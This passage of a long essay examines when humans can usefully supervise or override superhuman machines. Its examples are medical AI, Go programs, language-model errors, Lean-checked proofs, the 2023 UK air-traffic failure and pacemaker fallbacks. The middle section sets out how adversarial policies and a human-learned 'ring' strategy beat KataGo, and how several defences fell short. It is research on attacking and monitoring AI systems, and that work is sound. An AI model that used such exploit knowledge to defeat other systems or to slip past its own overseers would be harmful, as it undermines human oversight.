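This has become a practical dispute in medicine. In August 2026, the physician and bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla published the essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* in the medical journal JAMA. They argued that AI working alone will probably outperform physicians who use AI at five tasks: taking a history, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease. They expect AI to be ready to work alone in "some, maybe many" parts of care by 2030.

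They claim that physicians who supervise AI are likely to make it perform worse, and according to Medical Economics, they give two reasons. First, people tend to distrust algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate, especially if they are experts. Second, physicians who rely on AI lose skill, as has already happened to endoscopists who used it during colonoscopies. In terms of the override formula, distrust leads to more wrong overrides, and lost skill makes it harder to choose the right ones.

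The essay cites large performance gaps between AI models and physicians. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. In 159 simulated consultations, Google's AMIE, a medical conversation model, prescribed appropriate treatment 90% of the time, against 37% for primary care physicians. If gaps like these carry over to ordinary care, few physicians could be selective enough about when to correct the model for their corrections to help. GPT-4 and o3 have since had several successors, so the gaps have probably grown.

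The essay also cites chess, where engines eventually overtook teams of people and engines, though frequent draws make it hard to tell what people still contribute. Emanuel and his co-authors make an exception for radiology because, according to epocrates, AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians there. They acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases, and that a few recent studies found physicians equal to or better than AI. Two of the four have a financial interest in the outcome. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI health company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

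The American Medical Association, which represents physicians and has an interest in the matter, rejected the argument. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told the news site Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). He asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. The question is fair, but it is about what patients want rather than whether they would be safer. Whyte also argued that medicine is more than a collection of tasks, according to eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*.

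### What written cases leave out

In a more detailed reply, Robert Wachter, another physician, accepts that AI will often beat physicians when it receives a well-chosen set of facts, and that "we doctors may sometimes get in the way if we try to intervene". But in a real consultation, someone has to find those facts first. Most studies use vignettes, which are written case summaries. Whoever wrote the summary has already questioned the patient, decided what is relevant and left out most of the rest.

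Patients often don't know which details matter. *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes a response from Emanuel and Baker-Butler that deals mainly with this point. Wachter had cited an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople described a case to it than when it received the full vignette. Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that the laypeople were describing someone else's illness. One participant turned "the worst headache of their life" into a bad headache, which Emanuel and Baker-Butler think a real patient would not have done.

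Zeltzer and colleagues studied 461 real visits in which an AI questioned patients in an online chat and recommended treatment. The physicians could see the AI's recommendations but still made worse ones. This is better evidence than a vignette study because the AI had to gather the facts itself. However, people whose problems can be handled in an online chat are not typical of all patients, and the physicians may not have read the recommendations available to them.

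Amin and colleagues' model suggests why the choice of cases matters. In a vignette study, the physician and the AI read the same case description, so nearly all of their evidence overlaps. The physician then has almost nothing to add to a better-informed AI and can easily make its answer worse. The Kickstarter study also gave people and models identical summaries. At a bedside, by contrast, a physician may notice that a patient is confused, or know that they never take their pills. Studies that remove this advantage will underestimate how much a physician can contribute, but this doesn't show that the contribution outweighs the errors physicians introduce.

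A diagnosis score is also only one measure of care, since a more accurate diagnosis does not help a patient who cannot get the treatment or stops taking it. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?*, a 2026 article in the journal BMJ Digital Health & AI, accepts that AI alone can beat people with access to the same AI at complex medical reasoning, but notes that such tests do not reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji urges caution because of medicine's long experience with quality improvement efforts.

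Wachter compares physicians to hotel doormen. An automatic door can take over the doorman's most obvious task, but guests may then miss the other things the doorman did. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone, while physicians in the United States make the wrong diagnosis in about 12 million cases a year. That figure measures the room for improvement, but not how many of those errors an AI would avoid or how many new ones it would make that a physician could have caught.

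Each side is partly right, because they mostly address different parts of the job. A physician who examines the patient, gathers facts for the AI and makes sure treatment happens can be valuable even if they should almost never overrule its diagnosis. Few physicians work that way yet. Only 17% of those who use AI use it to help with diagnosis, according to a survey that eMarketer cites.

### Keeping a person responsible

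Some people want physicians to keep the final say even if that makes decisions somewhat less accurate. Two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, argue that a person must remain accountable for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes (reported in UVA Research News, *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI*, 2026). They think AI cannot weigh a patient's individual circumstances, accept risk or take responsibility for the result.

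Accountability is a weak reason to override an AI's individual diagnoses. Someone who is accountable for the results should want the most accurate process available, and if their overrides make it less accurate, they are accountable for that too. They could instead take responsibility for deciding where to use the AI, checking its results and stopping its use if those results get worse.

That kind of responsibility depends on good records. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that nobody can tell during a decision whether a person and an AI are doing better together than either would alone. This becomes clear only once people know the correct answers for many cases. An average can also hide a group of patients for whom the team does worse, or the extra hours that a small improvement took. A hospital that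 wants its physicians to override AI could record every override and what happened to the patient, then compare the ratio of good overrides to bad ones with the ratio it needs.

Parsons and Rodman have a stronger case where the right treatment depends on what the patient wants. A patient with cancer may prefer a shorter life without the side effects of chemotherapy. A physician who changes the AI's plan for that reason is relying on the patient's preference, not on better medical knowledge, so the AI's greater diagnostic accuracy is no reason to object. An AI could also ask patients what they want, but some may give a fuller answer to a person they trust.

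## Can people catch the failures of a machine they cannot match?

The override formula uses a single figure for a machine's accuracy, as if the machine were equally reliable in every case. But a program can be far better than any person on average and still fail in situations a beginner would handle. The best-studied example is KataGo, the Go program researchers used to judge professionals' moves.

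### A weakness in a superhuman program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program, the attacker, solely to beat KataGo. It practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and could look up how that copy's neural network would respond in any position. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The attacker won all 1,000 of its test games when KataGo played without search. It still won 97.3% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a high-end home computer, the attacker won 72% of 50 games.

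The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo fails to rescue the group in time. Its estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and drops sharply just before the capture, often only one move earlier.

The attacker is otherwise a poor player. Amateurs beat it easily, but it beats KataGo, which beats the amateurs. Elo ratings cannot represent this circle because they place every player on one scale.

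Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the researchers, learned the strategy from records of the attacker's games. Playing without computer help on an online server, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that handicap would almost never lose.

People also used the strategy to beat programs that the attacker had not trained against. The attacker itself won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. But Pelrine beat Leela Zero when it was searching 100,000 positions per move, and other people have used the same strategy to beat ELF OpenGo and several other programs.

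### Three attempts at a repair

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's training games from positions where the attack was under way. The original attacker soon lost almost every game. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired network, and it began to win again.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. For the second, they spent nine rounds alternating between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The table shows how often new or retrained attackers won. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI.

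| KataGo network | Defence | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| May 2023 | Training on attack positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | The same, for longer | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | The same, for longer | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | The same, with newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| Researchers' own version | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
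| Researchers' own version | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The defences made attacks harder, especially when KataGo searched more, but none stopped them. Even 512 positions per move is well above the 64 that Tseng and colleagues consider enough for superhuman play. The attacker that won 81% of its games needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train the network it beat.

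The third defence replaced the type of neural network. The best Go programs had all used convolutional networks, which process the board in small overlapping patches, so the researchers built a program with a vision transformer instead. It reached professional strength but had the same weakness. The researchers now suspect the training method, because a program that only plays against copies of itself may never reach the positions that would expose its mistake.

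Nearly all the reliable attacks were versions of the ring strategy. An exception was a "gift attack" that got KataGo to give away two stones and then lose because of a rule against repeating positions. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 network when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but worked less well when KataGo searched more.

The repairs may have helped more against people than against programs. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' collection of games, includes a win by Pelrine against KataGo's December 2023 network, but KataGo was limited to searching one position per move. The attack requires more precision as KataGo searches more positions, and people find the attack hard to learn.

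Even so, players still say they can use the weakness. Ke Jie, a Chinese professional with eight world titles who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said in August 2026 that people can beat the best programs by playing dumb. According to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), he described making chaotic moves that the program follows until it collapses, and said this can work even if the program starts with nine extra stones. This is a strong player's testimony, not a measured win rate.

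In ordinary play, the gap between the best Go programs and the best human players remains wide. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone head start. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that Shin lost the first game and won the next two, the last by avoiding fights and securing territory. Few people in the Go world had expected him to win the match, even with the head start.

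### What a human observer can notice

The Go results are a good reason to keep people watching a superhuman program. Someone who knows the ring attack can see that a group is in danger while KataGo's estimate still shows a near-certain win. The attacks that defeat repaired networks look similar to people, who find them all about equally easy to defend against. An observer could override one move to save the group, then let KataGo continue. The override would be justified because KataGo is far less accurate in such positions than it is on average.

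But it was a program that found the weakness, after the equivalent of about 2,200 days of computing on a single graphics processor. Professionals and amateurs had used KataGo for practice and analysis since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. People could watch for it only after a program had exposed it, and a similar search may reveal other flaws.

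An expert's surprise is also a poor sign that a machine is failing. KataGo's opening in the first game against Shin unsettled him so much that he thought of asking for a restart, according to 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), but KataGo went on to win. A supervisor who stopped the program whenever its moves baffled an expert would often stop it when it was playing well.

A strange move is therefore weak evidence of failure. A large group that the opponent can capture on the next turn is much stronger evidence, because anyone who knows the rules can confirm the danger. Observers are most useful when they look for bad results they can verify, even if they have no opinion about the moves that led there.

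### Failures on easy questions

KataGo's worst failures happen when an opponent sets a trap, but language models can fail on easy tasks without one. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find simple. In one, the model has to count how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

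The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and counted a set as solved only if the model answered every variant correctly four times. By that standard, the five models solved 86% of the sets on average.

If a model that is right 97% of the time made its errors at random, it would get all 16 answers right only about 61% of the time (0.97 to the power of 16). The actual figure is higher because errors cluster on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right. People can learn to expect a model's consistent errors, but when errors are inconsistent, a successful test is only weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed.

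The exam overstates how often models fail at easy tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development. They also dropped a set if fewer than three of four people solved its original question. Although this second rule favored questions people could answer, people working alone got only 90.8% of the remaining original questions right on average, less than the best models scored on the whole exam.

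People can still be useful for catching models' failures because they make different mistakes. Across 19 kinds of task, those that people found harder tended to be easier for the models (a correlation of −0.64). People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models struggled with counting objects and reading text in images, which were among the easiest tasks for people. A person checking a model's count therefore has better odds of catching an error than the average scores of people and models suggest.

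Many of these errors are hard to notice, though. In about 40% of the failures the researchers examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. If a model reports five mugs when there are four, the answer looks plausible, and a supervisor has to count the mugs to catch the error. People took a median of one minute on questions like this. At that rate, one person could check 480 answers in an eight-hour day, but would save no effort over answering the questions directly.

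### When is checking easier than doing?

Checking is most clearly easier than doing when the work is a mathematical proof that a computer can verify. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed more than 15 years earlier. The conjecture states roughly that if a polynomial's values stay between 0 and 1 but vary a lot, at least one of its variables must influence it substantially. One consequence is that quantum computers cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than ordinary computers need.

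*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (PSI, 2026) reports that PSI's research system, using a non-public Anthropic model, completed a proof on the third day of a run. Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, accepted it. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson wrote that he had not yet understood the proof and was no longer an expert on his own conjecture. He believed the result because Lean had accepted it and human experts had read and understood it.

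Human reading alone had already failed on the same conjecture. In 2019, two mathematicians published a 19-page proof. Aaronson worked through all of it, taking some standard facts on trust, and called it great in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*. The mathematicians later withdrew it after a colleague found what looked like a fatal flaw in one step. Someone who could not have written either proof can run Lean on a formal version and get a more reliable verdict than Aaronson got from careful reading.

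Lean can also check proofs that are too long for anyone to read. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean code. At five seconds per line and 2,000 hours a year, one person would need about 12 years to read it.

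Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement means what mathematicians intended. That is much easier than following the proof, because the statement is usually far shorter. People can also know that a proof is correct without understanding it. The 372 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026 included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. The proof came with a Lean certificate, but Aaronson (2026), in *Shtetl-Optimized*, wrote that apparently nobody had yet understood it. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for much of her career, found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

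A chess move usually comes with no checkable proof like a Lean certificate. To show that a move is sound, a player must answer every good reply, then every good reply to the next move, and so on. This is manageable for a short forced win. If the opponent has three legal replies at each turn, a checkmate in three moves leaves nine lines to check. But if a quiet move pays off only after ten moves, with three plausible replies at each turn, there are 59,049 lines. To check that move, a person needs an engine about as strong as the one that chose it, and must trust one engine's judgement of another.

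Mistakes can be easier to demonstrate than good moves. If the Go program KataGo fails to defend a threatened ring of stones, an observer can point to the capture without knowing the best move elsewhere on the board. This works only when the consequences of a mistake are close and obvious. Proving that a move slightly worsens a position can be as hard as proving that another is best.

### Acting on an alarm

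Whether an alarm is useful depends heavily on what happens after it sounds. Suppose a machine fails at one job in 1,000. An observer notices 90% of the failures in time but also raises a false alarm on 1% of the jobs that are going well. Over 100,000 jobs, the observer would raise 90 real alarms and 999 false ones.

If every alarm hands the job to a person who succeeds 1% of the time, the person rescues one job the machine would have failed and spoils 989 it would have done correctly. That success rate is about what the Elo formula gives Magnus Carlsen against Stockfish. If the alarm instead switches to a backup that succeeds 95% of the time, the backup rescues about 86 jobs and spoils 50. The observer who raises the alarms is equally good in both cases and doesn't need to be able to do the job.

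Stopping can be worthwhile even without a backup, if the work can wait. In this example, the observer causes 1,089 delays to prevent 90 failures, so stopping is worthwhile if a failure does more than about 12 times as much harm as a delay. If the observer raised fewer false alarms, stopping could be worthwhile for less serious failures too.

Sometimes people can also block a failure with a simple rule. Wang and colleagues' first attacker beat KataGo, when KataGo played without search, by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers then prohibited KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games. The rule weakened KataGo only slightly, since it still won about 46% of games against a copy without the rule. But the rule protected KataGo only from that trick, and the researchers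 trained the ring attacker against a version that already had it.

The ring attacker had low win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, so switching to a different program would have stopped it in most games. Switching would have been much less effective against a person who understood the attack. *Adversarial policies in Go* lists five other superhuman programs with the same weakness, so a backup can be as strong as the main system and still fail in the same situations.

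In this case, even an amateur could have taken over from KataGo and won, because amateurs beat the attacker. But the supervisor would have had to know that the opponent was a weak player using a trick that worked on KataGo. Against a strong player, the amateur would probably have lost a game that KataGo could have won.

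## What happens when the fallback is to do less?

When nobody can do a machine's job at the machine's pace, an organisation can still reduce the work to an amount people can handle. Britain's air traffic service did this on 28 August 2023, and official investigators later reconstructed the day almost minute by minute.

NATS, the company that controls most air traffic over the UK, needs a flight plan for each aircraft that enters its controlled airspace. The plan gives the aircraft's type, speed and route, and controllers use it to identify the aircraft and predict where it will go. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, sends the plans to NATS's control centre at Swanwick in southern England. A program there works out the UK part of each route and passes it to the system that supplies the controllers' screens. The program handles about 800 plans in a busy hour.

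### How one flight plan stopped the system

At 08:32, the program received the plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by a panel that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) appointed, describes how the program handled it. The program correctly found where the aircraft would enter British airspace, then looked for the point where it would leave. The airline's original plan didn't name that point, and the rules didn't require it to, so the program tried points further along the route until it found one whose code also appeared in the original plan.

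That code was DVL, which stood for Deauville in northern France. But the DVL in the original plan was Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which the aircraft would pass hours before it reached Britain. The program had therefore built a flight that left British airspace before entering it. The program treated this as a sign of corrupt data and shut itself down so that no false information could reach a controller.

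A backup system took over at once, received the same plan and shut down for the same reason. Both systems had stopped within about 20 seconds. The backup had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room, but it ran the same software on the same type of hardware. It could protect NATS against a broken machine but not against a mistake in the program.

Engineers restarted the software, and later the hardware, without success. The faulty plan was still at the front of a queue in another system, which sent it again each time the two systems reconnected. The engineers had paused the flow of new messages and believed nothing was getting through. According to NATS, whose own investigators also reported on the failure, this belief led staff to rule out a single bad plan and look for more complicated faults.

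It was a public holiday, and the engineer who could do a full restart was on call at home, about an hour and a half away. More than four hours passed before anyone contacted the manufacturer, whose engineers found the solution within half an hour. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, almost six hours after it had stopped.

### Sixty plans an hour

Staff at Swanwick could still type flight plans into the controllers' system by hand, at a rate of about 60 an hour. They had seven terminals for this, enough for their usual task of correcting the few plans the program rejected.

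At that rate, staff would need over 13 hours to enter one busy hour's plans (800 / 60). If demand had stayed at 800 an hour throughout the failure, about 4,700 plans would have arrived and staff could have entered about 350 of them. Staff entered a plan at each terminal roughly every seven minutes, so keeping up would have required more than 90 terminals.

The plans now arrived on a single printer and in a different format, so staff had to translate them before typing them in. NATS's other control centre, at Prestwick in Scotland, had two more terminals, but staff there had only learned to make small changes to existing plans. Even if they had been able to enter full plans at Swanwick's pace, the total would have risen to about 77 an hour, less than a tenth of normal demand.

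NATS also had some time, because the controllers' system always stores the next four hours of flight plans. But stored plans go out of date as aircraft change their route, speed, height or departure time, and staff had to enter those changes by hand too. They gave priority to aircraft already in the air, especially those due to enter British airspace within 30 to 40 minutes. That left little time to enter plans for flights still on the ground.

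So the four-hour store gave NATS only about two and a half hours before it had to restrict traffic. The panel asked whether storing more would help. NATS replied that it would still need restrictions after about two hours, because by then changes would be arriving faster than staff could type them in.

Eurocontrol imposed the restrictions by giving aircraft later departure times. The table shows the limits, which NATS tightened as its stored data ran down.

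| Time | Flights allowed per hour | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 08:32 | No special limit | Both automatic systems stop |
| 11:00 | 360 | First restrictions take effect |
| 12:30 | 60 | Stored plans are about to run out |
| 13:00 | 30 | Engineers have just isolated the faulty plan |
| 14:27 | 30 | Automatic processing resumes |
| 15:24 | Rising | NATS begins to ease the restrictions |
| 18:03 | No special limit | The last restriction ends |

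Staff could enter 60 flight plans an hour, but the lowest limit was 30 flights an hour, since staff also had to keep up with changes to flights already in the air. More aircraft flew than the limits suggest, because NATS's traffic managers looked for individual flights that controllers could safely handle and exempted 365 of them.

The rate of processing flight plans fell by more than 90% for six hours, but the day's traffic was only about 26% below forecast, with 5,592 flights in British airspace instead of 7,536. Many aircraft were already flying, others took off before the restrictions began, and the stored plans covered much of the morning.

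### People did not replace the program

This was a degraded mode. The staff at the terminals did far less work than the program, and nobody expected them to match it. Their work was sufficient because NATS and Eurocontrol kept enough aircraft on the ground. The fallback depended more on NATS's power to refuse traffic than on how fast people could type.

The panel judged the arrangement satisfactory for safety because nobody had reported a safety incident resulting from the failure. That is weak evidence, since serious incidents in air traffic control are so rare that a day could easily pass without one even if the risk had multiplied. A better reason to accept the verdict is that NATS set each limit according to how much flight data its staff could keep accurate, so controllers were unlikely to face many aircraft they knew nothing about.

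Most of the harm was on the ground. The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers. About 300,000 had their flights cancelled, 95,000 were delayed by more than three hours and at least another 300,000 had shorter delays. Some had packed their medicines in suitcases they could no longer reach. One disabled woman waited two days for a flight home from Portugal. Airport staff there repeatedly refused her the wheelchair she had booked, and she arrived in considerable pain. The panel put the total cost to airlines, passengers and others at £75 million to £100 million.

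NATS's usual performance measure captures little of this. It counts the minutes of delay that NATS causes, which came to about 65,000 across 575 flights for the August failure. But NATS (2023) estimated in its preliminary report that airlines also cancelled more than 1,500 flights that day. The panel recommended that the CAA find a way to include cancellations and knock-on delays in NATS's financial incentives. Otherwise, a fallback that prevents harm in the air by stranding passengers on the ground can look less harmful than it is.

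### Would more people have helped?

The panel asked what it would take to make manual entry a real substitute for the program. NATS estimated that about 200 extra staff, on duty around the clock for the busiest seven months of the year, could provide 80% of the program's capacity. They would cost £10.75 million a year.

The failure cost as much as seven to nine years of those salaries. If NATS expected such a failure once a decade, employing the extra staff for that decade would cost about as much as the failure, or somewhat more, and would prevent only part of the harm. Even so, the figures are close enough that cost alone doesn't settle the question, particularly since they leave out distress.

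NATS's other objection was that so much manual entry would introduce more errors and create an unacceptable safety risk. This is plausible, because the extra staff would spend nearly all their time waiting for a rare emergency and then have to type hundreds of plans an hour between them. The panel accepted both arguments and asked NATS instead to look for smaller improvements that would keep as much traffic moving as possible. The CAA's *Addendum* (2026) recorded this recommendation as complete in June 2026, nearly three years after the failure.

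A much smaller fallback would have worked better. If the program had set aside the one plan it couldn't process and carried on, a person could have entered that plan in a few minutes. NATS said it hadn't designed the system this way because the error stopped the program before it could remove the plan from the queue, and because the program couldn't determine whether one plan was faulty or thousands were. The panel disagreed and maintained that the system should have been able to isolate the plan.

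Later evidence supports the panel. In June 2024, NATS tested the original 2018 version of the software with the same flight plan. That version detected that the result made no sense, sent the plan to a person and continued with the others, so people would have had only one flight plan to deal with. The manufacturer had left out this check when it rewrote part of the program in 2021, and NATS didn't know the check had ever existed.

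### A pacemaker's basic mode

Sometimes nobody can take over, even for a reduced task. A pacemaker sends electrical pulses to a heart that beats too slowly, and no physician could do this by hand for a patient at home. Boston Scientific's Accolade pacemakers therefore have a simpler automatic fallback called Safety Mode. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Boston Scientific pacemakers linked to two deaths subject of FDA safety alert* (2024) describes it as backup pacing that nobody can reprogram.

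The pacemaker switches to this mode after three restarts within 48 hours, according to Cardiovascular Business' *FDA announces Class I recall of Boston Scientific pacemakers*. It keeps pacing the heart, but possibly only in a unipolar configuration, which uses the pacemaker's metal case as one of the two electrical contacts. The path between the contacts runs through the chest, so the device may pick up signals from nearby muscles, register them as heartbeats and withhold a pulse the patient needs.

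How much a patient loses with basic pacing depends on what their heart can do without help. Someone who needs only an occasional pulse may notice little. But the FDA, the US medical regulator, notes in its record of the recall that some patients need a pacemaker that coordinates the heart's upper and lower chambers. For them, basic pacing may be a poor substitute even when it works as designed.

Safety Mode is also permanent. NATS returned to normal operation the same day, but a patient whose pacemaker has entered Safety Mode needs surgery to replace it.

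The mode is meant for critical failures, but some of the pacemakers entered it because high battery resistance could trigger the switch while the device was exchanging data by radio. Like NATS's program, the pacemaker lost most of its functions because of a limited problem. A fallback that starts too readily can cause harm that the original fault would not have.

By 18 March 2026, Boston Scientific had reported four deaths and 2,557 serious injuries associated with the problem, according to the FDA's *Pacemaker Correction*. These figures cover the whole fault, so they don't show how many people Safety Mode itself harmed. They also don't show how many it saved. A patient who depends on a pacemaker is far better off with basic pacing than with none, but when Safety Mode keeps someone alive, the records may list only a malfunction.

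### When doing less is not enough

Whether a degraded mode is adequate depends mainly on how much of the work can wait. Let *D* be the normal demand per hour, *C* the amount the fallback can handle, and *E* the part of the demand that nobody can postpone. The fallback prevents the worst harm if

*C* ≥ *E*.

While it lasts, *D* − *C* cases an hour have to wait or go without.

Neither expression includes the machine's skill. If NATS bought a program ten times as fast and the number of flights stayed the same, entering 60 plans an hour by hand would be as useful as before. A wide skill gap makes the fallback worse only if people use the machine's extra capacity to offer more service or to take on work that cannot wait.

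**Some demand cannot be cut.** NATS could delay an aircraft at a European airport but not one already over the Atlantic, and its restrictions didn't apply to departures from outside Europe and neighbouring regions. Both kinds of flight were part of *E*. NATS could cope with them because there were few enough and it still had stored data for many of them. If the program had failed with no stored plans, staff would have had to enter data for every approaching aircraft at once. For a patient whose heart produces no reliable beat of its own, nearly every pulse is part of *E*, so the fallback has to supply almost all of them.

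NATS processed flight plans mainly by hand until it automated most of the work in 2004. By 2023, it had seven terminals and enough trained staff for occasional corrections, while airlines planned their schedules around a system that could process 800 plans an hour. Staff could still process plans by hand, but no longer enough of them to support those schedules. This can happen without anyone losing skill, because if demand doubles and manual capacity stays the same, the share that people can handle halves.

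Growth also uses up the spare capacity that a service needs to recover. Suppose an airline normally fills 90% of its seats and cancels a quarter of one day's flights. The stranded passengers would fill 22.5% of a normal day's seats, but only 10% are empty each day. Rebooking everyone would take more than two days even if every empty seat were on the right route. This helps explain why a six-hour failure on a Monday left some passengers unable to get home until the weekend.

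**Many failures at once.** If one airline has a bad day, its passengers can book with competitors and sleep in nearby hotels. In August 2023, all the airlines were short of seats at once, and the hotels near the airports quickly filled up. Each airline's emergency plan relied on resources that the others needed too. Similarly, NATS's two computer systems backed each other up, but the same flight plan stopped both.

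Short failures can also disrupt many flights. On 30 July 2025, NATS had a radar fault and reduced traffic while it switched to a backup system (Topham, 2025, *Air traffic control failure an isolated incident, says UK minister after meeting*). It fixed the problem in about 20 minutes (Aviation News Online, 2025, *UK air traffic control hit by technical glitch, over 100 flights cancelled*), but airlines cancelled 84 departures and 71 arrivals (Insurance Journal, 2025, *UK Air-Traffic Outage Caused by Radar Canceled 150 Flights*). The failure lasted about a twentieth as long as the one in August 2023 and led to about a tenth as many cancellations.

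These cases make fallbacks look worse than they usually are, because fallbacks that cause no disruption rarely get long reports. NATS runs about 270 systems and regularly uses fallback procedures during maintenance and minor faults. In the first ten months of 2023, only two such events caused delays, the August failure and a network fault in June. The June fault forced staff to coordinate with other control centres by hand and caused about 12,400 minutes of delay, a fifth of the August total.

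### What staff need to practise

Bainbridge's remedy of some hands-on control in every shift would be the wrong exercise for a task like NATS's. Seven people need to be able to enter 60 flight plans an hour accurately, for hours, from an unfamiliar printout. They don't need to reach 800 an hour, which no amount of practice would make possible.

Ordinary work provides some of this practice. Staff at Swanwick corrected rejected plans every day, so their typing skills and terminals were in regular use when the program failed. But practising a similar task is not always enough. The Prestwick staff also edited flight plans regularly but still couldn't enter a complete one.

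People also have to practise reducing demand. On the day, NATS's managers had to decide when to begin restrictions, how strict to make them and which flights to exempt. Flow managers following their checklist would have expected a failure of up to an hour. Staff elsewhere disagreed about what the four hours of stored data meant, and some thought restrictions could wait until it had nearly run out. If they had been in charge, too many aircraft might have been on their way by the time NATS acted. A drill that runs past the point where the stored data becomes unreliable would correct this mistake with far less disruption than a real failure.

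Repairing the machine takes different skills, and NATS was less prepared for that. Its controllers and incident commanders regularly rehearsed emergencies, but its on-call engineers and design experts didn't take part. No single person was responsible for the whole response. Staff suggested calling the senior experts or the manufacturer, but then kept trying to solve the problem themselves. NATS's investigators note that one expert could have joined while the on-call engineer was still driving to Swanwick. They also found that nobody had a single, accessible list of whom to call at each supplier.

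An organisation can permanently lose the knowledge of how to repair an old system. NATS had planned to replace the flight plan program by 2015 but now expects to do so in 2030, and the panel understood that the staff who know the old system will have retired by then. A typist can learn the manual procedure in training, but only someone who understands the software can restore the system so that the manual procedure is no longer needed.

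Returning to normal takes practice too. British airspace was at its quietest between 15:00 and 16:00, after the program had started working again. By evening NATS had capacity to spare, but airlines had already cancelled flights. At 20:30, Gatwick expected four arrivals an hour instead of the usual 20 or so. NATS had stopped its conference calls with airlines and airports at 15:00, before it lifted any restrictions. Earlier and more frequent updates might have persuaded some airlines to delay flights instead of cancelling them.

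Airlines and airports therefore need to rehearse with NATS, because they decide what happens to the passengers. An inquiry into a NATS failure in December 2014 had already found a serious lack of joint planning. The first industry-wide exercise took place in February 2025, according to the CAA's progress report, *Recommendations from the Independent Review of NERL’s August 2023 Flight Planning System* (2025). NERL is the NATS subsidiary that runs the system. The industry now plans to hold an exercise every year.

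## How can a fast, complex machine be kept within reach of a simple backup?

NATS had about two and a half hours before it needed to restrict traffic, but if the computers that stabilise an unstable aircraft fail, the aircraft can be out of control in under a second, before the pilot has understood what happened. Engineers can protect such a machine with an automatic backup controller that performs worse than the main one but is simple enough to understand thoroughly. The backup has the same problem as a chess player whose engine crashes, because the main controller may have put the machine in a situation the backup cannot handle.

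The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, keeps a machine within reach of a simple backup by restricting the main controller while it is still working. A complex, high-performance controller normally runs the machine, while a simple one that engineers have proved safe stands by. A switch checks each command from the complex controller before it takes effect. If the command could put the machine in a state the simple controller can't recover from, the switch gives control to the simple one.

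### Sorting a list with a program nobody trusts

Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a program that sorts lists. Suppose programmers have a fast sorter that is too complicated to prove correct. They also have bubble sort, which goes through a list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. It is slow, but simple enough to prove correct.

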